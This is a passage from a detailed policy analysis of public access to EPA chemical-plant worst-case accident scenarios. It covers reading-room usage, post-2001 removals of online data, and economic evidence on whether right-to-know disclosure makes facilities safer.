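One commenter thought it illogical for the government to track people who read the scenarios while plants could publish them without restriction. By August 2000, about 1,000 plants, or 7 percent, had told EPA that they had published theirs. The agencies answered that Congress had chosen both policies, and that plants releasing their own scenarios one at a time would not create a searchable national collection. This is a fair answer to the security question, but the agencies also refused to hand out those 1,000 plants' scenarios, although the Act allowed it. EPA published only a list of the plants, so a resident had to ask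 each plant for a document it had already made public.

Several commenters said that if the government was going to make the scenarios hard to see, it should at least require plants to improve security, hold smaller stocks or use safer chemicals. Orum had made a similar argument to Congress in 1999. The agencies replied that the Act required them to regulate the distribution of information and left no time to consider new duties for plants. That was true of this rule, but it didn't answer the commenters' main point. Restricting the scenarios removed some of the public pressure on plants, and nothing in the rule replaced it.

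In response to the charge that secrecy breeds complacency, the agencies agreed that it can, but said the rest of each plan was on EPA's website, where anyone could look up a plant's accident history and prevention measures and use them to judge both the plant and EPA's programme. They also expected people to use the website to find plants by zip code or county before visiting a reading room. In July 2026, EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* listed the reading rooms, the indicator system and FOIA requests as the working routes, and described the online data tool as offline, so residents now have to ask for a plant's accident history as well as its scenarios.

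## Access after September 11 and how often the reading rooms are used

The unrestricted parts of the plans stayed online for only about a year after the Department of Justice and EPA issued the rule. EPA took the whole plan database off its website on September 20, 2001, nine days after the September 11 attacks. Until then, anyone could download summaries of the plans in 50 state files, according to EPA (2002).

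No law required the removal, and people could still request the same information under FOIA. EPA officials told GAO that they were responding to the greater threat of terrorism rather than to a breach, and that they knew of no unauthorised access to the scenarios. They seem to have overlooked the scenario data that EPA had posted by mistake that spring.

The removal undid part of the 2000 compromise, which had left the rest of each plan online. Callers have to name the plants when they make an appointment, so after the removal, residents who didn't know which plants were nearby had trouble making one.

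EPA's other removals were haphazard. OMB Watch, the open-government group that had objected in 1999 to limits without a legal basis, used FOIA to find out what the agency had removed. EPA had shut down Envirofacts, its general public database, and restored it five days later. One regional office withdrew parts of its emergency contingency plan, while two others left similar plans online.

The documents also showed that in January 2002 EPA was considering a "tiered approach", in which some material would stay open to everyone and other material would go to "public partners" who logged in with a digital identity. This could have been a much more convenient form of partial disclosure than paper copies in reading rooms, because EPA could have checked who was reading without making them travel. EPA later gave officials an online login for the scenarios, but there is no sign that it offered one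 to the public.

GAO found that two EPA regions had begun running limited background checks on people who asked to see the scenarios, and that headquarters then advised the regions not to add safeguards inconsistent with the rule. State and local bodies kept sharing information with residents, but less of it than before the attacks. The Justice Department supported draft legislation to end general public access to the scenarios, but the public kept the right to read them on paper.

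In 2006 Congress authorised a separate security programme for high-risk chemical plants, and the Department of Homeland Security issued its rules in 2007. The rules created a new class of protected information for the plants' security assessments and plans, which residents could not see. The programme did not change who could read the worst-case scenarios, and neither did its lapse in July 2023.

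### The executive summaries

The 1999 Act did not restrict the executive summaries, although each had to briefly describe the plant's scenarios. This worried EPA after the attacks, and when two people asked for the whole unrestricted database, EPA persuaded them to accept it without the summaries.

In July 2003 EPA proposed to stop requiring plants to describe the scenarios in their summaries, and it adopted the change the following spring. EPA's *Policy Guidance Archive* lists a March 2004 fact sheet on that year's changes. Most plants had to file new plans by June 2004, so the old descriptions soon began to disappear from the official files. A plant could still volunteer a description.

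The security gain was probably small, because nobody could easily sort prose summaries to compare plants. The loss to residents was larger, because a summary was the only place they could read a plant's own account of its scenarios without an in-person visit. The Washington Post had relied on a summary for its 1999 articles about the sewage works.

### Private copies of the plans

Environmental and public-interest groups had copied the database from EPA's website before September 2001, and they put their copies online. EPA officials told GAO that these copies would go out of date because the agency wasn't posting the updated plans. OMB Watch posted the executive summaries, as the 1999 Act allowed, on the Right-to-Know Network (RTK NET), a website of environmental data.

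By 2009 OMB Watch was running RTK NET itself. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *RTK NET relaunches chemical risk data site*, the new version had a five-year accident history for every plant in the programme. OMB Watch later renamed itself the Center for Effective Government and closed in 2016.

The Houston Chronicle, which had used the site for an investigative series on chemical safety, then bought it. The newspaper had neither the time nor the money to repair the old code, so the Reynolds Journalism Institute at the University of Missouri rebuilt the site with journalism students, according to the institute's *Houston Chronicle, RJI partner to keep chemical company data site available*.

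EPA now mentions this "Right to Know" website when it explains why so few people visit the reading rooms, but the site does not appear to carry the restricted scenarios. The Right-to-Know Network's page on the plans, *Risk Management Plans (RMP)*, provides accident histories, the quantities of chemicals on site and lists of plants by state. *Hazardous Sites Near You?*, an SEJournal tip sheet for environmental reporters, states that the scenarios are missing and directs readers to the reading rooms for them.

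The tip sheet for reporters also wrongly describes the scenarios as showing how many people would die in a catastrophe at each plant. The FBI made much the same mistake in 1998, and it is an easy one to make because few people have seen the scenarios.

EPA's prediction about old data eventually came true. The site's plan data are from April 30, 2018. Plants must revise their plans at least every five years, so every plan in the collection should have been due for replacement by spring 2023.

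### What EPA counted and what it assumed

Most of the evidence on reading room use comes from filings that EPA sends to the White House budget office about every three years to justify the paperwork the rule imposes. The filings contain both EPA's actual counts and its assumed figures, which can differ widely.

GAO made the first count of visits to the reading rooms. Most of EPA's 17 rooms had no visitors before September 11, 2001. They had about 180 visits in 2002, and a little over 200 in all by early 2003. The Justice Department's 37 rooms had received fewer than 50 visits in total.

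It is unclear how use changed over the rest of that decade. In its 2013 *Statement Supporting the Renewal of Information Collection*, EPA reported that fewer people were coming but assumed 300 visits a year to federal rooms and 200 to state and local ones. It kept both figures in its 2016 statement of the same title. EPA's *Proposed Information Collection Request* of November 2018 still used the same total of 860 people and agencies.

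EPA's assumptions were much too high. Its 2022 *Statement Supporting the Renewal of Information Collection*, the next version to give counts, reports 76 visits for 2016 to 2018, down from 227 in the previous period. If 227 is a three-year total, as the wording suggests, the earlier period averaged about 76 visits a year, a quarter of what EPA had assumed for the federal rooms.

EPA's 2025 filing counts 36 visits in 2022 to 2024. The whole series looks like this:

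| Period | Visits counted | Visits a year that EPA then assumed for the future | Inquiries about an address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2002 | A little over 200 at EPA rooms, fewer than 50 at Justice rooms | Unclear | Unclear |
| About 2010–2012 | None given | 500 | About 300 a year (counted) |
| About 2013–2015 | 227 | 500 | About 260 a year (counted) |
| 2016–2018 | 76 | 500, in the notice of November 2018 | Unclear |
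| 2019–2021 | At least 37 at the EPA offices that replied | 15 | 349, 295 and 76 (counted) |
| 2022–2024 | 36 | 17 | 322 a year (assumed) |

Visits to EPA reading rooms fell from about 180 in 2002 to about 12 a year recently. Comparing only EPA's assumptions exaggerates the decline. The assumed number of visits fell by 97 percent, from 500 a year to 15, but much of that drop happened because EPA replaced a guess with something closer to a count.

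Nobody seems to have published visit counts for the Justice Department's reading rooms since 2003, although the department runs most of the rooms. When EPA asked its regional staff in 2021 whether the Justice rooms near them were open during the pandemic, most didn't know. EPA's count for its own rooms is also inconsistent. In one passage of the 2025 filing, all 36 visits are to headquarters in Washington, but in another the total also covers the regional offices.

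There is hardly any evidence of how often people use the state and local rooms. EPA contacted several agencies for its 2022 statement, and none had recorded a visit. EPA then assumed five visits a year, "to err on the conservative side", and kept that number in 2025 without asking again. Local bodies don't have to keep records of visitors, though, so some visits may have gone unrecorded. Staff in EPA's Region 7, which covers Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska, reported that those states had no state or local reading rooms for the plans.

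The figure of 322 address inquiries a year is also an assumption. It is the average of 349 in 2019 and 295 in 2020. EPA left out 2021, when it received only 76, because the service was down for two months. The outage explains little of the fall, since ten months at the 2020 rate would have brought about 246 inquiries. EPA used 322 again in its 2025 filing and gave no newer count, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether use of the service recovered.

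Even 322 would be less than 2 percent of the 20,000 people a year that EPA expected in 2000. EPA had also expected 1,500 local committees to request the scenarios, but by the early 2010s about 13 a year were doing so.

### Who uses the rooms

For the 2022 statement, EPA asked headquarters and seven of its ten regional offices about their visitors. The answers suggest two quite different groups.

Visitors to headquarters usually ask about nine or ten plants. In fiscal years 2019 to 2021, the reading room there had 23 visits and requests about 212 plants, an average of just over nine per visit. That is nearly a visitor's whole monthly allowance, so many would presumably read more if they could. EPA doesn't say who the visitors are, but they are probably professionals, such as reporters, lawyers or campaigners.

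Visitors elsewhere tend to request fewer plans. The office for the mid-Atlantic states reported that people typically asked for two to four. The Denver office had recently received two requests, each for one plant, and staff there thought that people were usually interested in a particular plant rather than an area. The distance to the reading room matters more to these visitors than the limit of ten plans, which hardly affects them.

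Detailed first-hand accounts of visits to the reading rooms by journalists or researchers seem to be rare. By 2003, EPA knew of several cases in which journalists had compiled lists of plants from the rooms, so a fair share of the early visits may have been by reporters. The lists gave each plant's name, its toxic chemicals and the number of people a release could affect. Chemical industry groups objected that terrorists could use them.

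Even the unrestricted data has helped reporters cover an emergency. During Hurricane Harvey in 2017, a flooded chemical plant near Houston lost control of its chemicals, and the company would not give reporters an up-to-date inventory. Matt Dempsey, the Houston Chronicle's data editor, already knew of the plant from the paper's earlier series, which drew partly on RTK NET, and said that this let the reporters ask more detailed questions. A reading room that requires seven days' notice would have been little help once the plant had flooded.

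### Why so few people go

EPA attributes the decline in visits mainly to the website RTK NET. In 2022 it expected the site to make visits "largely unnecessary", and it repeated the point in 2025. This explanation is weak because the site doesn't have the scenarios, which are the only reason to go to a reading room, and by 2025 its data were seven years old. The site may even increase visits, because it shows people which plants they could ask about.

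The timing also does not fit the idea that RTK NET replaced the reading rooms. The site had carried plan data for years before visits fell from 227 to 76, and it was becoming less dependable during the period of the fall, when its owner, the Center for Effective Government, closed and the site's future was uncertain. The closure itself might explain some of the fall. The Center had used plan data to study the risks to schoolchildren in every congressional district, and if its staff had been regular visitors to the rooms, their visits would have ended in 2016.

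Some people who might once have gone to a reading room no doubt settle for accident histories and chemical quantities online. But the site can't be the reason most rooms had no visitors in 2001, when the scenarios were new and EPA's own website still offered the same kind of data.

The pandemic reduced visits to EPA's headquarters reading room from 14 in fiscal year 2019 to 8 in 2020 and 1 in 2021. If all 36 visits from 2022 to 2024 were to headquarters, its room recovered to an average of 12 a year, almost the 2019 level. Still, EPA described a "continuing trend of decreasing numbers of visits" in 2025.

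Perhaps people don't want the information. The best evidence is the address service, which gets only about 300 inquiries in a normal year even though anyone can use it from home without showing identification. The effort of a visit can't explain that. But the service doesn't name the plant or the chemical, so many people would find its answer useless. The low number of inquiries may mean only that few people want to hear that they might be at risk from something unspecified.

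Public interest also seems to come in bursts. Visits jumped in 2002, after the attacks put chemical plants in the news and EPA took its database offline. The reading rooms were also new, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributed. The public meetings of 1999 and 2000 followed a similar pattern, and the one that drew a crowd was in a Nevada town that had suffered two accidents. People seem to want the scenarios when something has frightened them, and a system that requires planning ahead serves them badly then.

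Lack of awareness probably matters a great deal, though no one appears to have surveyed the public about it. EPA asked for public comments before its filings of 2013, 2016, 2022 and 2025 and received none, even from the groups that had fought for access in 1999. If EPA's own staff often don't know whether the nearest Justice Department room is open, residents are unlikely to know either.

Using a reading room takes more time than EPA officially estimates. In its filings, EPA assumes that a visitor spends one hour on everything from making the appointment to reading the plans, but its staff reported that people usually spend two to three hours reading at headquarters and four to five in the New England office. Neither figure includes travel. EPA (2000) records that commenters had warned about this.

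Most visits are to headquarters, which has a walk-in room. Convenience may explain this, but so may the unusually large number of reporters, lawyers and campaign groups in Washington.

The alternatives to visiting a federal room are no easier. EPA's *Accessing RMP Data* says that people can ask a plant for its plan but that the plant doesn't have to provide it. Coming Clean's *Your Right to Know*, a guide from a coalition of campaign groups, warns that information on the plants can be hard to get.

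On this evidence, the effort of visiting and lack of awareness probably explain more of the reading rooms' low use than RTK NET does. General demand for the paper scenarios may well be low too, but nobody can measure it while the scenarios are this hard to reach.

### Judging the rule by its visitors

The reading rooms have failed to inform the general public. If each of the 12 visitors a year reads ten plans, the public sees about 120 of more than 11,000 plans, or roughly 1 percent. EPA expects to spend 55 hours a year training federal staff to handle the scenarios and only 24 hours serving the people who come to read them.

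The steps meant to deter attackers also put off residents. The count would probably be low whether the rule deterred many curious residents or few were curious to begin with, so it doesn't show that the public doesn't care about chemical accidents.

The count also cannot show that the rule deters attackers, because someone who stays away leaves no record and the count would be the same if no attacker had ever been interested. It does suggest that no campaign group has used the rooms to rebuild the national database, which would take about 1,150 visits at ten plants each. EPA's rooms had far fewer visits than that in every three-year period with a count, although the Justice Department's rooms might have had more visitors than anyone has reported. By 2013 the agencies had ruled out a national database of visitors, and they had little reason to build one with so few names to track.

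Visit counts also understate how many people the information reaches. A reporter who copies out ten plants' figures can inform a whole city, as happened in the early 2000s. A rule that gave scenarios only to reporters and campaigners might achieve much of the good Congress hoped for if they kept visiting and publishing, but with about 12 visits a year, few can be doing so.

EPA could have tested these explanations, for example by letting residents of one state log in and read their local scenarios online, then comparing the number of readers with the number of reading-room visits in other states. That would have shown how much of the low use comes from having to travel to a reading room and read on paper. There is no sign that EPA tried this, and the rule would probably have needed an amendment first.

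The agencies kept the power to adjust the number and location of the rooms in response to public demand. That is risky because distance is one of the things that keeps demand low. Closing an unused room may save a little money, but it makes people in that state less likely to ask for the information. Thirteen states have already lost all their rooms since 2009.

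## Whether right-to-know laws make companies safer

The reading rooms have about a dozen recorded visits a year, too few to show whether disclosure makes plants safer. Economists have tested this with other right-to-know laws, mainly the Toxics Release Inventory and a 1996 law on drinking water. The water studies are fairly convincing. The evidence on toxic emissions is weaker than EPA suggested in 2000, and there is hardly any direct evidence on chemical accidents.

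### From published data to a safer plant

A law that requires only disclosure needs four steps to make a plant safer. People have to see the data, understand it and be able to act on it, and the company then has to reduce the danger, not just the figure it reports. If each step worked in half of all communities, independently of the others, all four would work in one community in sixteen.

Most people who hear about a local plant's pollution probably hear about it from the press. Bui and Mayer (2003), in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, counted more than 430 reports on the Toxics Release Inventory in major newspapers between 1988 and 1995, and thought that households learned more from the media than from the raw data. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, studied 25,523 plants and found that the press covered a plant's emissions more where more newspapers operated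 in the area. Companies can also inform the public directly. According to EPA, they explained their scenarios more successfully in places people already visited, such as shopping malls, than at the poorly attended meetings of 1999 and 2000.

An accident scenario is harder to interpret than most disclosures. *The External Costs of Industrial Chemical Accidents* (Guignet, Jenkins and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2016 EPA estimate that worst-case accidents at all the plants would affect about 177 million people, or 55 percent of the population. People who learn that their home is in a worst-case circle therefore learn only that they are in the same position as most Americans. The alternative scenarios would affect about 40 million people, so being inside one of those smaller circles is more informative.

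Even well-informed residents may be unable to get away from a plant, because moving house is harder than switching products and may mean selling at a loss. Bui and Mayer point out that community pressure works only if most residents care, if organising them is easy and if enough of them join in instead of leaving the work to others. The company may not mind if nearby houses lose value, and may even benefit if it wants to buy land.

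In *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, Bennear and Olmstead describe three ways disclosure could still change what a company does. Customers, investors or employees may punish a bad record, voters may demand stricter rules, and managers may make improvements because they have had to measure and report something, whether or not anyone outside the company reads the result.

Almost nobody visits the reading rooms. That hardly matters if companies improve because they have to work out their own numbers, but if they improve because neighbours, reporters or investors push them, the scenarios kept there probably achieve very little.

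### Share prices and toxic emissions

In June 1989 EPA released the first national figures on companies' toxic emissions. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, tested whether the figures were news to journalists and investors. Investors did react, and the share prices of companies that reported releases fell relative to the market.

That shows only that investors noticed. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most on the day the data were released later cut their emissions more than others in their industry, which suggests that financial markets can push companies to pollute less.

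Investors didn't pick companies at random, which weakens this evidence. The shares that fell most presumably belonged to companies with surprisingly bad figures. Unusually bad figures tend to improve the following year whatever investors do, and the biggest polluters also have the most to cut. The same problem undermines EPA's comparison of publicised polluters in its 2000 assessment.

The stock market can't be the whole explanation either. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied thousands of plants after EPA added hundreds of chemicals to the Inventory. Plants improved faster if they were small, close to their company's headquarters or owned by a private firm, which has no public share price to protect. Large firms cut their total emissions but did not significantly cut the most harmful ones. Because all these plants had to report, the study can show which kinds responded most but not how much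 disclosure achieved overall.

Falling share prices would do even less to prevent chemical accidents, because many of the plants in the programme are waterworks, and most of those belong to public bodies or non-profit organisations, which have no shareholders.

### Whether companies really polluted less

All this assumes that companies reported their emissions accurately. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, de Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared companies' reports of air emissions with the concentrations that EPA's monitors measured. When companies reported large drops in emissions, the measured concentrations did not always drop similarly.

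De Marchi and Hamilton also checked whether companies' figures followed Benford's law. Many sets of figures that span a wide range follow this law, under which the first digit is *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*). About 30 percent of the figures start with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. People who guess or invent numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern. Companies' reports for lead and nitric acid didn't fit it, and the researchers concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals.

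Neither test proves that companies cheated. A monitor picks up pollution from every source in the area, so its reading can stay high even if one plant has cut back. A strange pattern of digits can come from crude rounding or rough estimates, and it doesn't show whether true emissions were higher or lower than reported. The data may also become more accurate over time. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014) applied the same method to lead and found more accurate reporting in later years.

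*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the California Law Review, concludes that the Inventory does not cause companies to pollute less. It argues that most of the apparent reductions were "paper changes", such as sending waste to another company instead of releasing it on site. It also cites early research in which true releases were up to 2.5 times the reported figure.

This goes further than the evidence, because bad data make an effect hard to measure but don't show that it is zero. Even according to the article, some companies changed their behaviour soon after the law took effect, apparently because they had never added up their own releases before. The article also cites EPA's 2002 estimate that a report cost about $1,100 and took just under 20 hours of work, so even a small real reduction might be worth it. Still, the fall of more than 40 percent in releases reported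 to the Inventory can no longer be used to measure what disclosure achieves.

Bui and Mayer add two ordinary explanations. Massachusetts lost almost a third of its manufacturing jobs between 1988 and 1992, and factories that close stop polluting. Companies may also have overestimated their releases in the first years, while they were learning to calculate them, so later corrections would look like reductions in pollution.

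A plant can change its reported worst-case scenario without reducing the danger at least as easily as it can change its reported emissions. Just choosing a different model can shrink the circle that marks the area at risk. Inspectors can check a tank and its contents, but they can't measure how far a hypothetical release would spread.

### Do the neighbours react?

If residents learn that a plant is dirtier or more dangerous than they thought, houses near it should lose value. Bui and Mayer used this to test whether people in Massachusetts noticed the Inventory. They tracked the prices of houses that sold more than once, by ZIP code, and compared areas with larger and smaller reported releases. They found no detectable change in prices in response to the first figures or to later reductions, even in the half of the sample with the highest newspaper readership. The estimates were precise enough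 to rule out a rise of more than 0.5 percent after a large cut in emissions, or $1,000 on a $200,000 house.

Later studies of areas closer to the plants did find a response. Mastromonaco (2015) studied existing California plants that had to report for the first time in 2001, and Moulton, Sanders and Wentland studied industries across the country whose data first appeared in 2000. Guignet and colleagues summarise the results of both. Sanders separately found that new Inventory data changed what households believed about local pollution.

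Guignet, Jenkins and colleagues measured how house prices changed after accidents at plants in the Risk Management Program. *The Property Value Impacts of Industrial Chemical Accidents* (2022) covered Michigan, Ohio and Pennsylvania, and their 2023 study covered the whole country. In both, prices fell only after accidents that harmed or disrupted the surrounding community, for example by injuring residents or forcing them to evacuate.

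| Study | What residents could learn | Area | Change in house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bui and Mayer | First emissions figures and later cuts, Massachusetts | Whole ZIP codes | None detectable |
| Mastromonaco | Existing plants start reporting, California | Within 1 mile | Up to 11 percent lower |
| Moulton and colleagues | New industries start reporting, nationwide | Within half a mile of heavy emitters | About 8 percent lower |
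| Guignet and colleagues (2022) | Accident with effects offsite, three states | Within 5 km | 5 to 7 percent lower |
| Guignet and colleagues (2023) | Accident with effects offsite, nationwide | Within 5.75 km | 2 to 3 percent lower |

The first three results conflict less than they seem to. If a ZIP code has 5,000 homes and the 250 within half a mile of a plant lose 8 percent of their value, the average home value for the whole ZIP code falls by 0.4 percent, which is too little for Bui and Mayer's method to detect reliably. They acknowledged that they might have found a larger effect in a smaller area.

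Mastromonaco's result is probably the most relevant to accident hazards, because he thought buyers were reacting more to the news that a plant held large amounts of chemicals than to changes in its emissions. Residents would learn something similar from a worst-case scenario. The result also gives some support to the warnings in 2000 that hazard information could lower house prices.

The evidence from pipelines is more mixed. Before a fuel pipeline exploded in Bellingham, Washington, in 1999, living near it made no difference to house prices, but afterwards it did. After a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010, all households within 2,000 feet of such a pipeline received a letter, and prices didn't change. People may ignore a hazard until something goes wrong nearby, even if they receive an official letter about it.

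House prices can show that residents have noticed a danger, but not that the company has reduced it. When prices fall, residents who already own their homes also lose money, even though disclosure is supposed to help them.

### The best evidence comes from drinking water

In 1996 Congress required water suppliers to give their customers an annual report listing any breaches of federal drinking-water standards. Suppliers with 10,000 or more customers must mail the report, so economists can compare suppliers that face different disclosure rules but the same limits on contamination.

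In *The impacts of the "right to know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. The rule led those that had to mail their reports to cut total violations by 30 to 44 percent and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent. Large suppliers had each broken a standard about once every two years before the rule, so the cut in total violations is roughly one fewer per supplier every five to seven years.

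This is much better evidence than the emissions studies because smaller suppliers provide a comparison. If violations had fallen everywhere for some other reason, such as better equipment, the smaller suppliers should have improved too. But smaller suppliers may differ from large ones in other ways, and the evidence comes from only one state.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the test to 46,900 suppliers between 1990 and 2001. The duty to disclose grows with the number of customers:

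| Customers | How the supplier must share its report |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 | On request |
| 501 to 9,999 | In a public forum, such as a local newspaper |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | By mail |
| 100,000 or more | By mail and on the Internet |

They paired each supplier above a threshold with a similar one below it and compared how violations changed in each group after the rule took effect, a method called difference-in-differences. Violations fell by 0.023 per supplier per year at suppliers with more than 500 customers and rose by about 0.016 at the matched smaller ones. The difference between these changes, 0.039, is about a third of the 0.119 violations a year that the larger suppliers averaged.

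The reduction lasted for at least four years. When Baker and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the rule had started in each year from 1994 to 1997, they found no effect, so the two groups seem to have followed similar trends before the rule. They also checked whether suppliers had reduced microbes by adding more disinfectant, which can create chemicals that may cause cancer. Violations for those chemicals did not rise, though they were rare to begin with.

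The study has weaknesses. When Baker and colleagues left out suppliers with 10,000 or more customers and fully adjusted for size, the effect disappeared, so larger suppliers may account for most of it. They had to use customer numbers from 2014 to decide which rule each supplier had faced in 1998, although the result held when they dropped suppliers close to the 500-customer cutoff. States also fail to report some violations to EPA correctly. And a supplier can avoid a violation without making the water cleaner by choosing when and where to take samples, and earlier research found water suppliers doing this.

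Baker and colleagues conclude that disclosure itself matters more than the method, which fits their inconsistent results for mailing and Internet posting. In one model, posting reduces violations further and mailing doesn't, while in another, mailing does and posting doesn't.

But their main result can also be read as a comparison of two methods of disclosure. The smallest suppliers, the comparison group, already had to provide a report to anyone who asked. On this reading, the reduction of a third is roughly the benefit of publishing a report over making it available on request, so the method matters a lot. A reading room is much closer to providing a report on request than to printing it in a newspaper.

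It's also unclear why suppliers improved. In their commentary on the Massachusetts study, Bennear and Olmstead favoured political pressure as the explanation. They thought the exercise could hardly have taught suppliers anything new, because suppliers already had to report violations to the state. In the later national study, they and Baker favoured learning inside the organisation, because suppliers' response did not vary consistently with customers' income, race, education or politics. However, they had only county averages for these characteristics, which could hide differences between neighbouring towns.

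Customers' understanding of the reports is unlikely to be the main reason. Vedachalam and Nicholas analysed 268 reports and found that suppliers of all sizes communicated risk poorly, according to the Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Poor accessibility of water utilities' consumer confidence reports*. Perhaps managers don't want to tell customers about a violation in writing, even if few will read it.

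Publishing a worst-case scenario would probably have less effect than publishing a water report. A water report shows whether the supplier broke a legal limit. Customers can see that a violation is bad without knowing any toxicology, and the manager knows what has to change. There is no such limit for a worst-case distance. The closest thing to a list of violations in a risk management plan is the accident history, which the 1999 Act never restricted.

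### What researchers know about chemical accidents

A group at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School was among the first to analyse the accident data, which covered about 15,000 plants and their accidents between 1994 and 2000. Guignet and colleagues report that Kleindorfer and others in the group found more accidents at companies with more debt relative to their equity. If a shortage of money is part of the reason, publicity alone may not help much, because a company short of cash can't easily pay for a safer process.

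The group also found that accidents were more likely in counties with larger Black populations, as Cook, Guignet and colleagues (2026) recount in *Disproportionate Environmental Risks*. Cook and colleagues themselves studied smaller areas, using accidents from 2004 to 2019. They estimate that the share of Black residents in communities near a plant that has had an accident is almost three times the share in the rest of the country, and that the share of households in poverty is over 45 percent higher. Poorer residents may find it harder to organise, hire experts or move away, so a policy that relies on residents to pressure a plant may work worst where accidents are most common. The water studies found no such pattern, but a water supplier may improve without pressure from its customers.

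These studies describe where accidents happen. They don't compare plants whose neighbours could see the scenarios with plants whose neighbours couldn't, so they can't show how disclosure affects safety.

The data from Cook and colleagues help show what would be worth disclosing. Of the 17,437 plants they studied, 1,428 had at least one accident serious enough to require reporting, and 367 had more than one. Those 367 plants, about 2 percent of the total, had 53 percent of the 2,275 accidents. If accidents had struck all plants at random, we would expect fewer than one plant to have had four or more, but 95 did. Large sites with many processes naturally have more accidents, but a resident would still learn a good deal from a plant's accident record that the worst-case circle can't show.

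Neighbors also pay for accidents, through lower house prices. EPA estimated in 2000 that accidents cost about $650 million a year, almost all of it in companies' own losses. But Guignet and colleagues estimate that accidents with offsite effects from 2004 to 2019 cost nearby homeowners $39.5 billion, or about $2.5 billion a year. The average loss was $5,350 per home, and the losses lasted for at least 15 years.

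The two figures come from different periods and measure different things, and falling house prices are only a rough guide to the harm people suffer. But if Guignet and colleagues are even roughly right, neighbours bear a large cost that companies have little financial reason to prevent. That strengthens the case for making companies take it into account, through disclosure or regulation.

EPA's accounts of plants in Delaware and Nevada that changed their operations to avoid filing a public plan are more directly relevant than any of these studies, but they cover only a handful of cases and have no comparison group.

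### The fall in accidents since 2014

Accidents at plants in Program 3, the strictest tier, fell 45 percent, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, according to EPA's February 2026 proposal to revise the programme. The drop is too large to be chance, since counts of this size would normally vary by about ten from year to year.

It can't show whether openness or restriction works, because public access barely changed over those years. The scenarios stayed in the reading rooms, where few people saw them, and EPA didn't open its online map of plants until March 2024. Meanwhile, equipment, production and the rules on accident prevention could all have changed, and any of these changes could have affected the number of accidents.

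The count also depends on which plants are in the programme. When a waterworks replaces its chlorine with bleach, it may leave the programme and stop adding to the count, which is an improvement. But a plant that closes because its production moved abroad disappears from the figures in the same way.

Such numbers can easily mislead, as a comparison over a longer period shows. In the five years before they filed their first plans, plants had about 380 accidents a year. Cook and colleagues counted an average of 142 a year from 2004 to 2019. (Guignet and colleagues give 202 for the same period, probably because they include accidents too minor for plants to have to report.) Most of this fall came after the government restricted the scenarios, but that doesn't show that secrecy made plants safer. The programme's prevention duties took effect in June 1999, only weeks before the 1999 Act, and the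 number of plants later fell by about a fifth.

To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare plants whose scenarios were public with similar plants whose scenarios weren't. About 1,000 plants had voluntarily published their scenarios by August 2000, but safer companies may have been more willing to do so. A better test would be for EPA to publish the scenarios of half the plants, chosen at random.

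Even that could take a long time. Suppose 12,000 plants have 142 accidents a year, half the plants have their scenarios published, and publishing cuts accidents by a tenth. The plants with published scenarios would have about 64 accidents a year and the others 71. Chance alone often produces a gap that small, so the difference would take about 11 years of data to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. If publishing cut accidents by a third, as it did violations in the national water study, about a year would be enough.

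A large effect would be fairly easy to detect, but a small one could go undetected for a decade and still be worth having.

### Whether published data has helped attackers

There is even less evidence that publishing plant data helps attackers. In 1999 and 2000, officials had every reason to cite an American plot that relied on published plant data, but they cited none. The suspects in the Texas and California cases had no official scenarios to consult, and the San Diego group that read similar plans knew of no misuse.

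The Toxics Release Inventory lists the names and addresses of plants and the chemicals they release. About 23,000 plants reported to it in 1999. The Right-to-Know Network began distributing this data in 1989 and later added the unrestricted parts of the risk management plans. Investigators have therefore had many years to find a case in which this sort of information greatly helped an attacker.

But the lack of a known case is weak evidence that publication is safe. Someone who reads a public website while considering an attack and then abandons the idea leaves nothing for the police to find. Investigators may also not ask a suspect where the idea came from, or may keep the answer secret. The data that has been online for years leaves out the worst-case distances and populations, which the Justice Department considered the most useful to an attacker, so the lack of a known case doesn't show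 what would happen if EPA published those too.

Attacks are also so rare that a period without one can rule out only a high risk. If published data created an 11 percent chance of a successful attack each year, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of 25 years passing without one. Twenty-five years without a successful attack would make an annual risk much above 11 percent hard to believe, but would be consistent with a risk of 1 percent, which in the break-even example was high enough to justify withholding the scenarios.

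The FBI could narrow this gap by recording, whenever it investigates a plot against a chemical site, whether the suspects had consulted official plant data. It could publish the total every few years without naming a plant or a suspect.

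## Online chemical plant data restored and removed, 2017 to 2026

The 1999 Act restricted only the scenarios, but after the September 11 attacks EPA also took the rest of each plan off its website, including the names of the plant's chemicals and its accident history. From 2017, the agency reversed its position on how easy it should be to get this other information with every change of administration, though hardly any new evidence about attackers appeared in those years.

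### A right to ask the plant

On January 13, 2017, a week before President Obama left office, EPA published a rule that would have let anyone ask a plant about its chemical hazards and required the plant to answer within 45 days. The plant would also have had to announce what people could ask for and how, on its website, on social media or by similar means. EPA recounts this history in the Federal Register (2026).

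Under the rule, anyone could have requested information about any number of plants. But the rule did not create a public database, so people would have needed to know about each plant and send it a separate request. EPA wanted residents and first responders to be better prepared for accidents. Its impact analysis cited two studies that found benefits for nearby property markets and for the way communities allocate money to emergency response, but those findings did not show that plants would have fewer accidents.

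That June, the Trump administration delayed the rule. A federal appeals court threw out the delay in August 2018, according to EPA. But in December 2019 the agency repealed the duty to answer requests before any plant had to comply. EPA kept a separate 2017 requirement that plants hold a public meeting within 90 days of a reportable accident.

EPA now believed that the 2017 rule had "underweighted security concerns". It cited the Justice Department's 2000 assessment of the risks of posting the scenarios online, and argued that facts already public in separate places could reveal more about a plant's weaknesses when combined. It also objected that people could get the combined information anonymously.

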